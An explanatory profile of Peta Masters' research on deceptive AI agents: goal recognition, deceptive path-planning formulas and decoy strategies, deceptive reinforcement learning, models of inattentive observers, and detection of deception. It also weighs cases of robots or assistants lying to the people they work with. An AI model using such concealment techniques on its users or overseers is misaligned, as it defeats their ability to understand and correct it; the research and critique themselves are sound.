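# Peta Masters on machine deception as a useful capability and a risk

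## Who Peta Masters is and what she means by deception

Peta Masters is a computer scientist who studies how a machine can hide its purpose from an observer, and how the observer might see through the attempt. She works in a small branch of artificial intelligence (AI) where researchers treat deception as a design problem, with definitions and formulas. They see it as both a threat and an ability that machines may legitimately need, for instance to protect privacy.

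Masters came to the subject late. In an undated candidate statement, she describes herself as "for years an actor and writer" who entered academia through Open Universities Australia because AI fascinated her. She took her doctorate at RMIT University in Melbourne, under Sebastian Sardina and Liz Padgham, with a thesis on goal recognition and deception in path-planning. She then held a research post at the University of Melbourne, where computer scientists, psychologists and magicians were trying to turn stage conjurors' techniques into something a software agent could use. The grant for that work, which ran from 2018 to 2020, was titled "A Computational Theory of Strategic Deception", according to the university's *Deceptive AI* project page. From 2022 to 2024 she held a research post at King's College London, on the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub. There she studied what she calls the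 flipside, which is why people come to trust autonomous systems even when they probably shouldn't.

The Royal Academy of Engineering then awarded her a two-year UK Intelligence Community fellowship, also at King's, to study how AI can identify and mitigate deceptive behaviour. King's College London's staff page, *Peta Masters*, which is also undated, lists this post. In her candidate statement for election to a board connected with AAMAS, a leading conference on autonomous agents, she describes the Hub job as past and the fellowship as current, so the statement almost certainly dates from 2024 or later. If the fellowship directly followed the Hub job, it would end during 2026, so she may have left the post by December 2026.

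### Goal recognition

Her technical work starts from goal recognition, which means inferring from an agent's actions which of several possible goals it is pursuing. For example, someone who sees a neighbour leave the house with a towel and goggles might infer that the neighbour is going to a swimming pool. The agent can be a person, a robot or a character in a game, and the observer inferring the goal can be a person or a program.

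Programs used to infer an agent's goal by matching its observed actions against a library of known plans and taking the goal of whichever plan fitted. Around 2010 Miquel Ramirez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a calculation. For each candidate goal, a planning program finds the plan that takes the least effort while including the observed actions, and the plan that takes the least effort while avoiding at least some of them. The less effort the first plan takes relative to the second, the more probable the goal. Sensible agents don't waste effort, so if the observed actions would be a wasteful detour on the way to some goal, that probably isn't the goal.

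For movement through a map, Masters and Sardina found something much simpler. In 2017 Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, set out the rule this way:

costdif(s, g, n) = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

Here s is the place where the agent started, n is where it is now, g is a possible goal, and optc is the cheapest cost of getting from one point to another. The rule takes the cost of the journey still ahead and subtracts the cost of the whole journey from the start. As that difference rises, the goal's probability falls. (The rule assumes that the observer had no reason to favour one goal over another beforehand.)

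On a grid where each step costs 1 and diagonal moves are impossible, one possible goal, A, lies ten steps east of an agent's start, and another, B, lies ten steps north. The agent walks four steps east. A is now six steps away and B is fourteen, so their cost differences are 6 − 10 = −4 and 14 − 10 = +4. The observer should favour A because its cost difference is lower.

Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, make each goal's probability proportional to 1/e^(β × costdif). The modeller chooses β, which determines how strongly the formula favours A in this example. With β at 1, the odds on A are about 3,000 to 1. With β at 0.1, A's probability is only 69%. The ranking of the goals is the same either way, and most of the theory of deception below needs only the ranking.

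An efficient agent is very easy to read under this rule. Each step along a lowest-cost route reduces the remaining cost to the agent's goal by the full cost of the step, and no step can reduce the remaining cost to any goal by more than that. So after four efficient steps of cost 1, the real goal has a cost difference of −4, and every rival goal has −4 at best. A rival can tie with the real goal but never beat it, and it ties only when the agent's position also lies on a lowest-cost route to that rival, as happens when two destinations share the same road out of town. Once the agent has left every such shared route, the real goal alone ranks first.

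The rule uses only the agent's start and current position, so the route in between makes no difference. An analyst can therefore work out the observer's beliefs for every spot on the map before the agent has moved, a result Masters and Sardina compare to a heat-map. Both features matter for what Masters did next. The simplification loses almost no accuracy. It ranks goals differently from the Ramirez and Geffner calculation only in the unusual case where every optimal route has to pass through the observed points.

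The weak spot is the assumption that the agent is more or less rational. Masters and Sardina addressed this in a later article, *Expecting the unexpected* (2021). According to the abstract reproduced by the University of Melbourne, even slightly irrational behaviour makes the best recognition systems give counter-intuitive answers, so they propose a formula that gives less confident results as the behaviour becomes less efficient. This is relevant to deception because a deceiver behaves inefficiently on purpose.

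### The same problem turned round

When a program ranks the possible goals of an agent by how likely they look, it also ranks them by how unlikely they look. Masters and Sardina call this a "simple proposition" and base their whole approach to deception on it. An agent that can run the observer's calculation can tell, at every point on the map, how far its real goal is from being the observer's best guess. It can then choose a route that keeps the real goal looking unlikely for as long as possible. Masters and Sardina call the problem of finding such a route deceptive path-planning.

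Suppose the agent's real goal on the grid is A. It first walks four steps north, which swaps the figures and makes B look like the destination. Then it walks four steps east, which leaves it ten steps from each goal. Both cost differences are now zero, so the observer can only guess. The agent then has to head for A, and its first step in that direction breaks the tie. The whole trip takes eighteen steps instead of ten.

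All of this works only if the agent judges the observer correctly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, which Masters co-wrote, that the observer may be naïve, suspicious of a trick, or somewhere in between. A plan that is optimal against one model of the observer is optimal in practice only if the real observer reasons the same way, which they think unlikely. Their methods therefore don't use an explicit model of the observer.

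Masters and her co-authors at Melbourne say researchers rarely acknowledge a related distinction. Some people build goal recognition systems to identify an agent's actual goal, while others build them to predict what an observer will *believe* the goal is, even if that belief is wrong. A deceiver needs the second kind of prediction. Her 2025 paper, *Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals*, generalizes this point, arguing that every deception exploits particularities in the deceiver's model of its target, whether the target is a human, a machine or a team of both.

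### Hiding the real and showing the false

Liu and colleagues report that psychologists mostly use "deception" as a pejorative term for fostering or maintaining false beliefs in other minds. Computer scientists have had to loosen this definition in two ways. First, a machine may be the one deceived, and it isn't clear that a machine has beliefs. Second, some deception seems to be part of ordinary intelligent behaviour and can benefit the one deceived, which comes up especially with robots designed for social contact.

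Masters defines deception as "the distortion of perceived reality". She takes the definition from Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell, two American writers on military deception, who used it in a 1982 book under their shared pen name, "J. Barton Bowyer". The definition carries no moral judgement and doesn't mention belief. The field had not settled on a definition, and the call for papers for DeceptAI (2021), a workshop she co-organised, begins by stating that there is no dominant theory of deception.

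In Bell and Whaley's account, a deceiver can distort perceived reality only by hiding what is real (dissimulation) or showing what is false (simulation). The three ways to hide something are to mask it, to repackage it as something else, and to dazzle the observer with confusing information. The three ways to show something false are to mimic a real thing, to invent a new one, and to set up a decoy. A serious deception usually combines several of these methods to serve a larger objective.

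Masters and Sardina turned the two terms into conditions that a program can check at each step:

- Dissimulation occurs when the real goal is no more probable, in the observer's eyes, than at least one other goal. They measure the ambiguity with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is highest when all the goals look equally likely.
- Simulation occurs when some false goal is strictly more probable than the real one. Its size is the gap between the two. After the four steps north in the grid example, with β at 0.1, the gap is 69% minus 31%, or 38 percentage points.

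The formal version is narrower than the theory it comes from. Whaley held that strategic deception always involves both hiding and showing. Masters and her Melbourne colleagues give the example of someone who hides coins in a jar and so also shows, without saying it, that there is no money in the house. Under the 2017 definitions, though, an agent can dissimulate without simulating. At the point ten steps from both goals, it has hidden its destination without making a false one look more likely than the real one. Whaley could reply that the agent is still showing something false, namely that it hasn't made up its mind. The formulas don't represent that, because they include only beliefs about which goal the agent has.

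*Strategic* deception, the term in the title of the Melbourne grant, is deliberate deception used as a means to an end, which excludes accidents and white lies. The Melbourne project's demanding test was whether a machine could devise deceptive strategies against people by reasoning about their perceptions, beliefs and intentions. Liu and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from the usual technical approach to privacy, which adds random noise to a learning program so that outsiders can't reconstruct its rewards. That noise is added without regard to what the observer already suspects, whereas a strategic deceiver assumes that the observer has a list of likely goals and uses the other goals on it to obscure the real one.

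### The 2021 survey

Masters surveyed the wider field with Wally Smith, Liz Sonenberg and Michael Kirley in "Characterising Deception in AI: A Survey". It appeared in *Deceptive AI* (2021), a volume of workshop papers she edited with Sarkadi, Wright and others. The survey starts from a prediction made in 2000 that artificial agents would become deceptive. The prediction almost certainly came from the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose article of that year, *Artificial liars*, is subtitled "Why computers will (necessarily) deceive us and each other". Castelfranchi expected deception between machines as well as between machines and people, some of it well meant.

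The survey sorts deceptive AI into five categories: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing. Familiar cases fit these labels fairly well, though the matching is this report's interpretation, not the survey's. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if a judge takes it for a person, is a clear case of imitating. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an escort driver in Paris obfuscates by taking a road that makes some progress towards all three possible destinations. A conjuror tricks the audience by taking something out of a pocket as cover for putting something else in, and the Melbourne project aimed for software that could do the equivalent.

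Castelfranchi's undated abstract *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* has good candidates for the other two. It describes a calculating bidding agent that conceals how much its owner would pay, because an honest bid would waste the owner's money. It also describes software that advises people as some doctors do, saying little about side effects so as not to discourage the patient. Everything the software says could be true, but the emphasis steers the patient's decision, which is close to what "reframing" suggests.

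On the same reading, most of Masters's own technical work is obfuscating. Her papers on path planning and reinforcement learning are about keeping a real goal from standing out. A route that makes a false goal look like the best guess is closer to tricking, and her research on stage magic is squarely about tricking. She has done much less on imitating, at least in the systems she builds. Calculating is harder to place because all her deceivers calculate, but they work out what an observer will think, whereas the bidding agent seeks a better price.

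This scheme is broad enough to include machines that have no plan to deceive anybody. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites Masters and her co-authors in describing a type of deceptive AI that depends on how people perceive a machine's behaviour rather than on its ability to reason, and puts ChatGPT in this class. In the researchers' survey of 220 users, 54% said they had received over-simplified answers and 42% outdated ones, both of which the researchers counted as deceptive. They recruited only people who had already received deceptive answers, so the figures don't measure how common such answers are. About half of the users held the designers responsible, and 21% blamed ChatGPT itself. An outdated answer can distort perceived reality, so it passes Bell and Whaley's test, but it is strategic deception only if a person or machine meant it to mislead.

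## Why she thinks machines should sometimes deceive

Masters and Sardina briefly give their reasons for studying machine deception at the start of their 2017 paper. Their main example is a convoy taking a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer plans to send an assassin once the destination is clear, so the convoy needs a route that hides the destination for as long as possible. They also cite research on games, where characters who lie and cheat are more believable and more fun to play against than honest ones, and an argument from social robotics that robots could usefully deceive the people they deal with, some of whom are vulnerable. They call deception a key indicator of intelligence, citing a study of children's lies.

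These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. If deception indicates intelligence, AI researchers have a reason to study it, but that alone is no reason to want machines that deceive. The convoy is a much better argument for such machines, because almost nobody thinks a convoy has to be honest with an assassin about its route. The social robots are the hardest case, and Masters and Sardina only report that others have argued for them.

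*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023), which Masters co-wrote, adds two more reasons. First, as people come to use AI systems as teammates, personal assistants and driving aids, they will expect these systems to deceive on their behalf as well as to detect deception. Second, designers who know which actions could mislead people can make sure people understand a machine correctly. The second reason should appeal even to someone who never wants machines to deceive.

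### Privacy or deception?

Masters and Sardina remark that when researchers advocate deception, they sometimes prefer to call it "privacy protection". Is there any difference besides the name?

Encryption protects privacy without deceiving anyone, because an eavesdropper knows that the message is unreadable. A convoy carrying a VIP has to move in plain sight, so it must hide its destination either by dissimulation, which means taking an ambiguous route, or by simulation, which means heading for a decoy. Both protect the VIP's privacy, but an assassin who sees an ambiguous route may still guess the destination, while a successful decoy sends the assassin to the wrong place.

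The 2017 definitions count both as deception, but Price and colleagues regard an ambiguous action as essentially truthful, because an observer who knows that the real goal is one of a set hasn't been deceived. Their usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of "deception", and it treats deception as one way of achieving privacy, which is the purpose.

The label "privacy" also suggests that the observer has no right to know. That is true of the assassin, but much less obviously true of a police officer following a smuggler.

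### How close a deceiver can get

On a map where the observer can see everything, the deception always ends, because the observer eventually sees the agent stop. Every route therefore has a last deceptive point, the last place where some other goal looks at least as likely as the real one. After that point, the real goal is the observer's single best guess.

A deceiver wants the point where its route stops deceiving to come late. Masters and Sardina measure lateness by how much of the distance to the goal the agent has closed, which they call path completion, rather than by the number of steps taken. Suppose one route stops deceiving after 312 steps, with 200 still to go, and another after 203 steps, with 10 to go. The first deceives for longer, but the second gets the agent much closer to its goal before the observer works out where it's going. An agent that circled a decoy forever would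 deceive for more steps than either, but would never reach its goal.

Path completion is limited because, near each goal, that goal is always the observer's best guess. The distance within which this holds is called the radius of maximum probability, and the last deceptive point can't lie inside the real goal's radius.

To find the radius, Masters and Sardina look for the tipping point between the real goal and a decoy, where the observer finds the two equally likely. Let a be the cost of getting from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to the decoy, and c the cost from the real goal to the decoy. They put the tipping point on a cheapest route between the two goals, at a distance β from the real one and so c − β from the decoy. Under the cost-difference rule, the two goals are equally likely when

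β − a = (c − β) − b

which gives

β = (c + a − b)/2

With several decoys, the smallest β is the one that matters.

For example, suppose the real goal is 10 units from the start, and a decoy is also 10 units from the start and 8 from the real goal. Then β is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4. A second decoy, 12 units from the start and 6 from the real goal, has a β of (6 + 10 − 12)/2 = 2. With both decoys available, the agent can stay deceptive until it is 2 units from its goal. (A real map may have no location exactly at the tipping point, in which case the agent has to use one slightly further out.)

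The most useful decoys are therefore close to the real goal but further from the start. If the real goal lies exactly on the way to the decoy, β is zero and the agent can keep deceiving the observer until it arrives. If the decoy lies on the way to the real goal, β equals c, so the decoy is no use once the agent has passed it. The grid in the previous section was poorly suited to deception. Its two goals were 20 steps apart and each was 10 from the start, so β was 10, and the agent could not get closer to its goal than it was at the start without ending the deception.

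### What deception costs

Masters and Sardina tested four strategies on 50 route-finding problems that used maps from video games. They added three possible destinations to each problem at random. The simplest strategy is to go to a decoy and then to the real goal. The second is to go straight to the tipping point and then to the goal. The third does the same but leans towards the decoy whenever there is a choice of routes. The fourth also goes through the tipping point, but on the way there it avoids every place where the observer's best guess would be the real goal.

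The table gives the average cost of each route and the percentage of routes that were deceptive at three points on the way to the radius.

| Route | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% of the way | 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the tipping point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Tipping point, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
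| Tipping point, avoiding every revealing place | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going to the decoy first made the route 74% longer than the shortest path. The last strategy made it only 15% longer and was deceptive at every point tested before the radius. Its main drawback was that it took thousands of times longer to compute than an ordinary shortest path, though calculating the observer's beliefs in advance would remove most of the difference.

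A deceptive route can add little distance and look sensible. Masters and Sardina say their result shows that a fully deceptive path can also be "fully rational". That is a little generous, since the route is still longer than it needs to be, but an observer wouldn't see much of the pointless wandering that people tend to expect from a deceptive route. At the first checkpoint, before the shortest path had left the roads it shared with routes to other destinations, it was itself deceptive in 78% of the problems.

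### Beyond maps

The 2017 method needs a map. Many AI systems instead use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The reward function sets those rewards and so defines the agent's goal. Liu and colleagues designed agents that pursue one reward function while making it hard to tell which of several they are pursuing.

The agent in their "ambiguity model" has estimates of how much future reward each action will bring under its real reward function and under each fake one. From these it calculates how likely each reward function looks, given its actions so far. It then considers only actions that make progress towards its real reward, and picks the one that would leave an observer most uncertain. It ignores a fake once pursuing it would no longer make sense, which stops the agent from zigzagging between destinations. A second design, the "irrationality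 model", gives some weight to actions that make no sense for any of the reward functions.

A naive recognition program rated an honest agent's real goal as 24 percentage points more likely, on average, than the most likely alternative. The ambiguity model reduced that gap to 16 points, and the most irrational agent reduced it to about 1. However, some irrational routes were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

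Liu and colleagues also told 69 people that an agent might be hiding its destination, then asked them to guess the destination after seeing a quarter, half and three-quarters of its route. After a quarter, they did little better than chance. Overall the deceptive agents misled them, and more so with five possible destinations than with three. But with three destinations and three-quarters of the route visible, people guessed the ambiguous agent's destination slightly more accurately than the honest one's, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. The warning also made people misjudge honest agents early on, presumably because they mistook an honest approach for a feint. The participants earned $4 each and had little at stake, so people with more at stake might do better.

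One of the researchers later found a weakness in the ambiguity model. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) explain that the agent learns its estimates by practising honest routes, then has to rely on those estimates in places that honest routes never reach. In their version, the agent practises the deceptive routes instead.

Price and colleagues went beyond navigation. Their test problems include a robot hand stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, trucks and planes delivering packages, and an agent using keys to open locked cells. Some of their planners use landmarks, which are things an agent must do to reach a given goal, such as picking up a certain key. An agent can mislead the observer by first completing the false goal that shares the most landmarks with its real one. In the delivery problems, this raised the average cost of a plan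 from 13.7 to 22.3. A goal-recognition program failed to rank the real goal first for 90% of the deceptive plan, compared with 44% of the honest one.

In all three kinds of problem, less efficient plans deceived more. This limits what we can conclude from the 15% figure, which comes from game maps. Price and colleagues note that complex problems such as deliveries typically have fewer optimal plans than route-finding does, which leaves less room to deceive efficiently. Their definition also partly explains the trend, because it counts an action as deceptive only if no optimal plan for the real goal could start with it, so a deceptive plan is never optimal. But they found the same trend when they measured deception by the errors of recognition programs, which don't use that definition.

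### An independent test

In *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022) compared Masters and Sardina's decoy-first strategy with their own planner. In their first study, 320 people saw part of a route and guessed where it was going. Both the decoy-first route and the new planner's route misled people significantly more than the shortest path, and more than a route from an earlier method for robot motion.

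The decoy-first strategy did badly in the second study, which had 240 people and four possible goals. The decoy was on the way to the real goal, so the supposedly deceptive route was just the shortest path. Savas and colleagues describe the strategy as visiting the decoy nearest to the real goal, but the version in the 2017 paper picks the decoy with the smallest β, which counts against decoys close to the start, so it might have picked a different one here. Their studies are good evidence that people fall for decoys, but they didn't test the strategy of hers that did best in 2017.

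They also ran their planner on a map of Manhattan with real travel times. When it had 40 minutes to arrive, it took a route that seemed to head for the decoy, but when it had only 30, it went straight to the goal.

### Observers who learn

Masters and Sardina assume an observer who is naive, meaning she doesn't expect deception, and rational, meaning she expects agents to behave efficiently. They admit these assumptions are simplifications but defend them as reasonable for one-time or first-time encounters. They expect that an observer who saw the same agent repeatedly would adapt.

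This defence works better for some deceivers than for others. The convoy may only have to fool the observer once, but anyone planning an assassination would surely consider, even on the first day, that they might be being tricked. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because its participants struggled even though they had been warned. The assumption of rationality matters too. Savas and colleagues show that no route can mislead an observer who expects an agent to wander at random, and in that case their planner takes the shortest path.

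In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested deceptive routes against an observer that learns. In each of 400 encounters, a neural network predicted the destination from roughly the first half of a route, then received the correct answer. The ambiguity model that Masters co-wrote did fairly well at first, because the network had trained only on honest routes. But the model takes much the same path every time, and the network learned to recognise it. Cao and colleagues built a planner that adjusts after each encounter and tries to anticipate how the observer will change. It hid the destination best throughout, though its routes were slightly longer. They then added pirates who chased the agent towards whatever destination the observer predicted. Capture rates rose for every method as the observer gained experience, but most slowly for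 the new planner.

After each trip, the new planner received the probability the observer had given each destination, which a real convoy wouldn't get. Cao and colleagues didn't test the 2017 method, but it would probably do badly too, because it calculates one best route and would take it every time. The method might be fine for a single VIP visit, but not for a van that delivers cash to the same bank every week.

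Most of this research also assumes that the observer only watches. According to *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), earlier methods do not let the observer interfere with the agent's surroundings, for instance by closing a road. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), which plans for teams of agents, still assumes a passive observer who expects optimal paths.

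### Who may deceive whom

An assassin could use the formula for β just as well as the convoy could. The 2017 paper doesn't discuss this, but Savas and colleagues do in an ethics statement. They warn that deceptive machines could do harm without regulation and public education, and cite the risk to public trust in robots. They defend their research as a first step towards understanding the dangers, developing countermeasures and informing regulators. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on somebody building the countermeasures.

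Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, consider a different case, in which a machine deceives someone on its own side. They asked 147 people to imagine a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a team member falsely reports that an area is clear, because this steers the other member to the right place faster than a discussion would. Some participants judged a human deceiving a human, some a robot deceiving a human, and some a human deceiving a robot. Opinion split into camps for and against. People were more comfortable when the robot was deceived, but when the victim was human, it mattered little to them whether a person or a robot was lying.

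The argument in favour is that a lie might save lives. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare it to the old medical practice of keeping bad news from patients for their own good. But doctors and patients now support that practice less, and the comparison also raises objections. One is that it's unclear how anyone could consent in advance to being deceived. In a 2004 British case, a surgeon was at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis. Another objection is that the harm accumulates. A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust declines as the practice becomes known. People could also gradually lose trust in a robot that works with them for years.

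They also point out that such a robot needn't be malicious or have misunderstood human values. Slight changes to algorithms that Chakraborti had already developed, some of them to help robots explain their decisions, would be enough. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that knows its user well enough to tell white lies that get the user to eat healthily.

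*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* asks of negotiation whether the deceiver has invited the other party's trust, and the same test can separate these cases. The convoy passes because it never invited the assassin to rely on its route. A game character passes too, since players expect tricks. A rescue robot or a care robot does invite trust, so the good it achieves by lying has to outweigh the objections about consent and cumulative harm. The test isn't sufficient, though, because the assassin who hides his own route also passes, and his deception is wrong because of what he plans to do when he arrives. Masters's convoy is therefore a strong argument for letting machines deceive adversaries for a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't support letting robots deceive the people who rely on them.

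## Why she thinks deceivers must be detected, and how

Savas and colleagues defended their research on deception partly as a step towards countermeasures, and Masters has been trying to build one. Her fellowship at King's starts from the premise that nobody can counter a deception without first recognising it, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2024*. Recognising a deception is hard because a successful one gives its victim no reason to look for it. The victim may find out only when the deceiver reaches an unexpected goal, or never.

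The fellowship has three aims:

1. Identify the techniques that deceivers use on people, define them formally, and check that they work.
2. Build a goal recognition program that reaches the conclusion a human would reach, even when that conclusion is wrong.
3. Build a "behavioural deception filter", which runs the human-like program, examines how it reached its conclusion, and strips out any behaviour that could have manipulated it. What remains should point to the deceiver's real motive.

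Masters's 2025 paper, *Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals*, proposes a system that can detect deception because it can be deceived. A program immune to a trick might find the right answer without showing that there had been a trick, or what the deceiver wanted people to think.

That second piece of information matters because the fellowship also aims at "deceiving the deceiver". For Masters, detecting deception is partly a way to deceive more effectively. Suppose a smuggler drives towards one port to draw customs officers away from another. Officers who work out his real destination can wait for him there, but he may turn back if he sees nobody at the decoy. If they also know what he expects them to believe, they can send a marked car to the decoy port so that he thinks his plan has worked.

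### A program with human weaknesses

Masters had already done much of the groundwork for the second aim at Melbourne. In 2021 she, Michael Kirley and Wally Smith introduced extended goal recognition, a model of what a forgetful and inattentive observer will believe about an agent's goal. They offered it as a tool for deceivers. In the fellowship, she applies the same idea to defending against deception.

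Standard goal recognition assumes that an observer notices and remembers everything in view. In their article on stage magic, Masters and colleagues point out that magicians fool people who can see the whole performance and know that a trick is coming. One of their examples is Dai Vernon's "Triumph", in which a spectator picks a card and returns it to the pack. The magician turns half the pack face-up, shuffles the halves together, and cuts the cards a few times, letting the spectator glimpse cards facing both ways. Then the magician spreads out the pack, and every card is face-down except the chosen one.

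The model represents four weaknesses that help to explain why tricks like this work.

The simulated observer attends to only one event at a time. Each event has a score for how noticeable it is compared with everything else happening at that moment, and another for relevance, meaning how well it fits an efficient route to one of the known goals. The model multiplies the two scores and keeps the event with the highest result. Suppose two events are equally noticeable, each scoring 0.5. One fits an efficient route perfectly, so its relevance is 1. The other would turn an eight-step journey into a ten-step one, so its relevance is 0.8. The results are 0.5 and 0.4, and the observer misses the second event, although it happened in plain view. In "Triumph", the shuffle is such an obvious thing to watch that the spectator can easily miss whatever else the magician is doing.

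**Memory.** At each step, the model multiplies the strength of every memory by a decay factor and drops any memory that has become too weak. Less relevant memories fade faster. For example, with a starting strength of 1, a decay factor of 0.8 and a cut-off of 0.3, a fully relevant memory lasts until the sixth step, but one with a relevance of 0.5 lasts only until the second. If the observer forgets where the agent started, the model substitutes the earliest place still in memory, so it calculates the costs of the wrong journey.

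Many standard programs start with the prior belief that all the goals are equally likely and never revise it. The extended model uses the probabilities from each step as the starting point for the next. For example, a spectator who has seen the shuffle continues to assume that the pack is mixed.

**Confidence.** In section 1, the modeller chose β, the number that controls how strongly the probability formula favours the leading goal. In the extended model, β depends on the agent's latest move:

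β = e^(progress − cost)

Here "cost" is the cost of the move, and "progress" is how much closer the move brought the agent to the goal the observer already favoured. A move straight towards that goal makes the two equal, so β is 1, its highest value. A single step directly away from it gives e^(−2), or about 0.14. The magician's cuts have the same effect as moves towards the favoured goal, because each glimpse of a face-up card confirms what the spectator already thinks.

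Oddly, this definition of confidence means that the observer learns a lot from moves that confirm an existing belief but very little from surprising ones. When β is close to zero, the formula treats all the goals almost alike, so the latest observation barely changes the probabilities.

Masters and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which an agent zigzags between two false goals before travelling to its real one. When the agent arrives, the standard model assigns the real goal a probability of 49%, higher than either alternative. The extended model assigns it 4%, and 96% to the false goal the agent approached first. A false belief can therefore persist even within the radius of maximum probability, where deception had to end according to the 2017 theory.

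Some of this stubbornness comes from how the model counts evidence. At each step it multiplies the previous probabilities by a likelihood that depends on the agent's progress since the first remembered point, so it counts the early moves repeatedly when it should count each move once. People may well make the same mistake, but that needs testing. An earlier experiment by Mor Vered and colleagues offers some indirect support. Its participants ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too soon, and stuck with it when the evidence turned against it. Masters and her co-authors suggest that updated prior beliefs could partly explain this.

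### The MindTrails calculation

To show all the weaknesses working together, Masters and colleagues used MindTrails, a two-player game designed to allow the kinds of deception that magicians use. One player carries coloured tokens onto a grid and tries to link two fixed anchors with a trail of red tokens. The other tries to work out which anchors these are and block the trail. Everyone can see a token's colour while it is moving. Once on the board, it looks like all the others unless an empty shuttle passes over it and briefly reveals its colour. The first player can mislead the opponent by laying red tokens near the wrong anchors and later passing a shuttle over them, as if by accident, to remind the opponent of them.

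The calculation covered six possible pairs of anchors, so a random guess would give each pair a probability of about 0.17. After two turns, the standard model gave the real pair 0.21 and the false pair 0.16. The human-like model gave the real pair 0.16 and the false pair 0.30.

The researchers call these results "indicative" and say they had not formally evaluated the model. The numbers come from a single worked example with no human players. They show that the model can be wrong in the intended direction, but not whether people would make the same mistake or feel as unsure as 0.30 implies. Testing that would require asking players for their guesses after each turn and comparing them with both models.

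The researchers think their lessons from magic go "a long way towards explaining" why conspiracy theories and fake news survive contrary evidence. In the model, a few confirming observations can raise one explanation's probability close to 1. That probability then becomes the prior belief for the next step, and the alternatives start with probabilities so low that even good evidence for them has little effect.

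This is a plausible account of how a belief can become entrenched, but it explains much less than the researchers suggest. The model is about guessing where an agent is going. It leaves out loyalty to a group, distrust of official sources, and the pleasure of knowing a secret, and the researchers didn't test it on anyone who believed a conspiracy theory.

### From conjuring to manipulation

More recent work on the first aim, *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026), includes some of these social pressures. It reports on a workshop where specialists in fields from cybersecurity to marketing examined 21 factors that help deceivers fool people. The report concentrates on techniques that repeat a falsehood through several channels and those that use "emotional accelerators", such as trust, ego, urgency and social proof (the sense that everyone else is doing it), to push people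 into acting against their own interests.

Extended goal recognition could probably handle repetition, since each repeat is another observation that confirms the belief. It has no obvious way to represent urgency or ego. A fraudster who says a bank account will close in ten minutes wants the victim to act before thinking, and may not need the victim to be very confident of anything.

The fellowship proposal describes the principles that professional deceivers exploit as "known to work". That is a reasonable starting point, but a magician can perform a trick successfully for years while being wrong about why it works. *Challenging Magicians' Intuitive Insights* (Wincza and Kuhn, 2025) questions magicians' intuitions about the role of audience participation. Gustav Kuhn also worked with Masters on the list of 21 factors. A programmer needs to know why a trick works more than a performer does,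 because a filter has to recognise the mechanism behind it. The fellowship does plan to verify the techniques as well as collect them.

### Is there a working filter?

As of December 2026, Masters does not seem to have published a working behavioural deception filter or a test of one. *Inside Deception* describes her programme as still formalising what makes deception possible. The publication list of the research group HIDE Lab, which includes her papers up to 2026, has no title about a finished filter either, though the list is incomplete. Secrecy is not an obvious explanation, because the Royal Academy of Engineering says these fellowships support unclassified research.

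The proposal doesn't explain how the filter would examine the human-like program, but extended goal recognition suggests one method. The filter could remove one weakness at a time and see whether the most likely goal changes. In the MindTrails example, removing all of them changes the most likely goal from the false pair of anchors to the real one. An analyst could learn how the deception worked by finding which weakness made the difference.

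This approach has two problems. People also overlook and forget things when nobody is trying to deceive them, so a changed answer wouldn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. And some deceptions don't depend on human weakness. The routes that Masters and Sardina designed in 2017 mislead even an observer who sees everything and forgets nothing, so the filter would have no weakness to remove. It would need another clue, such as wasted effort, and the best of those routes wasted very little.

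A filter that overcame these problems would also be useful to the wrong people. The assassin could use it to find the convoy.

### What makes people suspicious

The fellowship also supported an experiment on human observers. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues note that security staff and machine learning systems have few examples of the subtle behaviour that comes before a crime, so they used planning programs to generate some. They describe suspicion as the state of mind of an observer who is unsure of an agent's motives and sees a risk of harm.

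They recruited 30 people, who each watched 15 videos, giving 430 valid trials. The videos showed warehouse robots that might be stealing boxes, hospital robots that might be about to sabotage a scanner, and vehicles that might be bringing together a dangerous combination of chemicals. Some agents went straight to a safe goal, some went straight to a dangerous one, and some loitered near a dangerous one. "Obfuscating" agents kept a dangerous goal and another goal looking about equally likely. Deceptive agents took detours that disguised their approach to a dangerous goal. Participants could press "Suspicious" to alert security and then "Stop" to halt the agent, or press "Safe" if satisfied that it was harmless.

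| Behaviour | Trials with "Suspicious" pressed | Average steps before the press | Trials with "Stop" pressed | Average distance from nearest dangerous goal at the "Suspicious" press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 12.6% | 13.8 steps |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 16.2 | 81% | 14.7 steps |
| Deception | 88.4% | 30.2 | 79.1% | 11.6 steps |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 23.9 | 74.1% | 11.3 steps |
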